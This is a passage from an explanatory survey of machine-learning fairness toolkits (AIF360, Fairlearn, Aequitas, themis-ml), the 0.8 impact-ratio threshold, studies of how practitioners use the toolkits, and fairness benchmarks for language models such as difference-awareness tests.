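4. The call returns a new data set with the same people and income categories but altered features.

The repair code came from Feldman's co-authors. In at least one version of AIF360, the disparate impact remover imports it from BlackBoxAuditing, the package for Adler and colleagues' auditing method.

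The call takes three lines, but the user still has several decisions to make.

Disparate impact repair needs features whose values can be ordered, but toolkits often turn a category such as occupation into a set of yes-or-no columns. If 20% of one group and 10% of the other are nurses, full repair has to record some nurses as non-nurses, or some non-nurses as nurses, to make the two groups' shares match. The Alan Turing Institute warns on its *Disparate Impact Remover* page that the method can create artificial distributions that don't reflect real data.

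Feldman and colleagues repaired data for race and sex together by treating each combination as its own group. Lale, a Python library that wraps AIF360's remover, instead puts people who belong to every reference group, such as white men, into one combined reference group. If everyone else forms a single comparison group, the repair ranks white women and black women together and leaves any gap between them.

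The R example also runs the remover at a repair level of 0.8, which is unrelated to an impact ratio of 0.8. After a repair at that level, the ratio can still be far below 0.8.

The repaired data can still include the protected attribute. MathWorks, which has its own version of the disparate impact remover in MATLAB, tells users not to use the attribute as a separate predictor after the repair. A model that uses both race and the repaired scores can set a different cutoff for each race.

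AIF360's `fit_transform` repairs whatever data set the user gives it, but a single new applicant has no one to be ranked against. The source code of Holistic AI's disparate impact remover includes a second call for test data. That call requires each person's group, so an employer who used it on test scores would run into the 1991 ban on adjusting scores by group.

After all this, the user still has to train a model on the repaired data and measure the impact ratio of its predictions.

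### Fairlearn, Aequitas and themis-ml

| Toolkit | Group measures | Individual measures | Ways to reduce gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Fairness 360 | Impact ratio, parity gap, error-rate gaps | Consistency and others | Nine methods, including the repair |
| Fairlearn | Parity gap, equalized-odds gap, ratios | None | Correlation removal, constrained or adversarial training, separate cutoffs |
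| Aequitas (2018 version) | Ratios of selection rates and error rates | None | None, since it only audits |
| themis-ml | Parity gap | Consistency, situation test | Relabelling, reweighing, sampling, changes to training or predictions |

Microsoft started Fairlearn in 2018, and the project moved to independent governance in 2021. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that calculates any performance measure for each group, and ready-made functions that measure gaps in statistical parity and equalized odds. They deliberately avoid legal terms in the documentation because fairness in AI is related to discrimination law but distinct from it.

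Fairlearn's closest equivalent to Feldman and colleagues' repair is `CorrelationRemover`, which adjusts the features until none of them correlates with the protected attribute. Zero correlation is the weak form of parity that Darlington proposed in 1971. Suppose everyone in group a scores 50 on a test, while half of group b scores 0 and half scores 100. Both groups average 50, so score doesn't correlate with group, and `CorrelationRemover` changes nothing. A cutoff of 75 selects half of group b and nobody from group a. The repair would give both groups the same distribution of scores.

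In constrained training, the user limits a gap between groups, such as the difference in their false negative rates, and the algorithm repeatedly trains an ordinary classifier on reweighted data to find an accurate model within that limit. Dwork and colleagues' linear program is similar, but its constraints compare pairs of people instead of groups. For an existing model, Fairlearn offers Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets a separate cutoff for each group.

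Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) built Aequitas, a University of Chicago toolkit, for policymakers as well as data scientists. It divides each group's selection rate or error rate by the same rate for a reference group that the user chooses. A measure passes if the ratio lies between τ and 1/τ. Setting τ to 0.8, following the four-fifths rule, gives a range of 0.8 to 1.25.

Applying this test to ProPublica's COMPAS figures, with white defendants as the reference group, reproduces both sides of the dispute. COMPAS passes on the share of higher-risk labels that proved wrong (a ratio of 0.90) but fails on the false positive rate (a ratio of 1.96).

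Ratios are also an awkward way to compare error rates. False positive rates of 2% and 1% fail the test even though they differ by only one percentage point, while rates of 49% and 40% pass.

People who tried Aequitas before its release complained that it had too many measures and no guidance on which to use. Saleiro and colleagues responded with a "fairness tree", a set of questions that leads to a measure. Under the tree, if a decision could hurt people, such as an inspection that can end in a fine, the user should mostly look at false positives. If the decision mainly helps people, as with housing assistance, missed cases matter more.

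themis-ml took most of its methods from the data-mining tradition. Bantilan (2017), in *Themis-ml*, implemented Kamiran and Calders's relabelling, reweighing and sampling, and Kamishima and colleagues' penalty, but not Feldman and colleagues' repair. The toolkit does measure individual fairness, with consistency and a "situation test" much like the one Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed in 2011. But on Bantilan's consistency scale, 0 means no discrimination and 1 means the maximum. Zemel and colleagues' scale, which AIF360 follows, runs the other way, so a user who switches toolkits could easily read a terrible score as a perfect one.

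Friedler and colleagues also published the code for their 2018 comparison of fairness methods, which Bellamy and colleagues call one of the more extensive libraries. It includes Feldman and colleagues' repair, Kamishima and colleagues' penalty and one of Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes methods, and other researchers can add their own methods. But it is mainly for testing methods, and AIF360 is easier to build into a working system.

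### Why individual fairness is rare in software

For individual fairness, the main toolkits offer only scores like consistency, because individual fairness depends on a similarity metric. Ilvento calls the need for a new metric for each kind of decision the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice. IBM has separate software for individual fairness, called inFairness.

A programmer can compute an impact ratio from two facts about each person, their group and the decision they received, and an employer may well have both on file. Checking the Lipschitz condition requires each person's chance of every outcome and a distance between every pair of people. Somebody has to write a formula for the distances, and a formula for loans will not work for parole.

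A toolkit can avoid asking for a similarity metric by measuring distance on the recorded features, as consistency does, but the features' units then implicitly set the metric. If the software uses raw numbers, a $1,000 difference in income counts for much more than a 50-year difference in age. Rescaling every feature to the same range fixes that problem but treats all features as equally important, which is also a judgement about the task.

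*FairExpand* (2025) addresses individual fairness on graphs, such as social networks, when similarity information is available for only some pairs of nodes. Its version of the Lipschitz condition includes a constant L that multiplies every distance. Doubling L has the same effect as doubling all the distances, so even someone who knows which people are most alike still has to decide how much difference in treatment to allow.

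### How 0.8 became a pass mark

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, checked how seven fairness products present the impact ratio. Six, including AIF360, Aequitas and commercial tools for lenders, suggested a threshold of 80%, and Fairlearn did not.

Some of the toolkits' wording went well beyond the four-fifths rule. Aequitas's example report gave a "pass" to any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25, including disparities in false positive rates, which the rule doesn't cover. The documentation for audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, described the ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. The ratio was never a legal requirement, and the EEOC has since voted to rescind the rule.

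The danger is that teams will aim for the threshold. AIF360's web demonstration shows a colour-coded range of values that count as fair. Suppose a firm has 500 applicants from each group and selects 250 from group a. Selecting 201 from group b passes and selecting 199 fails, though a difference of two people is too small to separate a fair process from an unfair one.

Leaving the threshold out doesn't solve the problem by itself. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a recommended value in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 80% from AIF360.

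They propose dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's and reporting the lowest ratio, which is closer to the original rule than Feldman and colleagues' definition. They also want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact", and criticise the remover for encouraging the idea that a data set is fair if its ratio is above 0.8. These criticisms seem right, although the remover's most common failing in later tests was changing too little.

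The four open-source packages in their survey had a combined total of over 670,000 downloads by February 2022, and Fairlearn accounted for well over half. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

### What happens when practitioners try them

In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits with what practitioners said they needed. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), they found a steep learning curve and little guidance on choosing a tool.

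Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, observed eleven practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. The practitioners built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary school students should get extra tutoring. They then spent an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360 and applying one of them, while explaining their thinking aloud.

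Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring features such as sex. None of the seven considered whether other features might be proxies. They had the toolkits available but still used the "fairness through blindness" that Dwork and colleagues had argued against ten years earlier.

The software also influenced how participants defined the problem. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade, five switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one thought through what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive feature would mean for these students.

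The study is small, and the researchers recruited the first participants through personal contacts. Participants also had only an hour with unfamiliar software, which was bound to encourage shortcuts. But they said they would do the same at work. In a separate survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. The survey probably overstates interest in fairness, since 71 people started it and only 21 finished.

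Of 39 survey respondents, 32 said they would explore a toolkit to learn fairness concepts and terminology, so the names of methods matter. One participant found Fairlearn's `CorrelationRemover` more intuitive than AIF360's `DisparateImpactRemover`, and the Fairlearn name does describe its method more accurately.

*From Expectation to Habit* (2024), a study of why software practitioners adopt fairness toolkits, recommends promoting them by demonstrating concrete benefits and building them into daily work, with less effort spent on social proof or making the tools enjoyable. Similarly, ten of the eleven participants in Deng and colleagues' interviews said a toolkit must fit easily into their existing workflow. A fairness check that runs automatically every day is more likely to be used, but people may stop asking whether it is the right check.

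### Who still maintains the software

Most fairness toolkits don't last long. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, studied 61 of them on GitHub and found that 53% had become inactive within three years. They classified 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports a similar active share, 20 of 62.

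The best-known toolkits are in better shape. Mim and colleagues count AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas as active, though a project needs only one code change in six months to qualify, and Aequitas took more than 200 days on average to resolve a reported problem. The number of copies that other developers had made of AIF360's code to build on rose from 514 in Deng and colleagues' study to 838, and the number for Fairlearn rose from 280 to 418.

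The toolkits need maintenance because they depend on other software that keeps changing. AIF360's disparate impact remover, for example, relies on another team's package to do the repair. AIF360's programmers delayed loading that package because it could trigger warnings.

Some of the fastest growth has been in tools for language models. Mim and colleagues report that activity surged in 2023 and 2024 at LangTest, which tests language models, and at Microsoft's SafeNLP. They link the surges to the release of ChatGPT.

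### Do the criteria work for language models?

IBM recommends AIF360 only for problems with well-defined protected attributes, such as allocating resources or assessing risk. The fairness criteria also apply easily when a language model makes that kind of decision. DiscrimEval, a benchmark from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans and jobs, and compares a model's probability of "yes" for people who differ only in age, gender or race. This comparison tests the Lipschitz condition for people at distance 0, using a preset similarity metric that treats such people as identical.

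Most of what a language model writes is not a decision, though. An essay or an answer to a history question has no favourable outcome and no pool of applicants, so there are no selection rates to compare. Researchers have mostly tested whether the text changes when the group changes, and treated any change as bias.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that whether a model ignores group differences is often the wrong test of fairness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They point out that Dwork, Hardt and Lipton, each with colleagues, had explicitly considered using protected attributes in prediction, and that researchers working on generated text seem to have forgotten this.

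Sometimes the right answer depends on the group. The US draft applies only to men, and a synagogue can restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. A model that treats every group alike will get both cases wrong. Hardt and colleagues objected to statistical parity on similar grounds, because it can rule out a perfect predictor.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them the same. Four sets are *descriptive*, with factual answers about subjects such as law or religion. The other four are *normative*, with questions whose answers depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

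They use two scores, *difference awareness* and *contextual awareness*. Suppose that, on the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, a model picks the correct group 600 times, the wrong group 100 times and "no difference" 300 times. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60. If it also picks a group on 200 of the 1,000 questions where it should treat the groups the same, its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing gives one-third on both.

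They tested ten models from late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. All ten models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the problem with the benchmarks doesn't depend on which models people test.

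Wang and colleagues gave three of the larger models four prompts telling them to be unbiased, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also began to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

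The normative questions are open to dispute. One set is about whether more should be done to increase the representation of, say, black or white Americans in an occupation. The marked answers are based on the view that affirmative action is right where a group is underrepresented, so someone who rejects affirmative action would mark them differently. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to pick the sets that suit their task and values and not to average across them.
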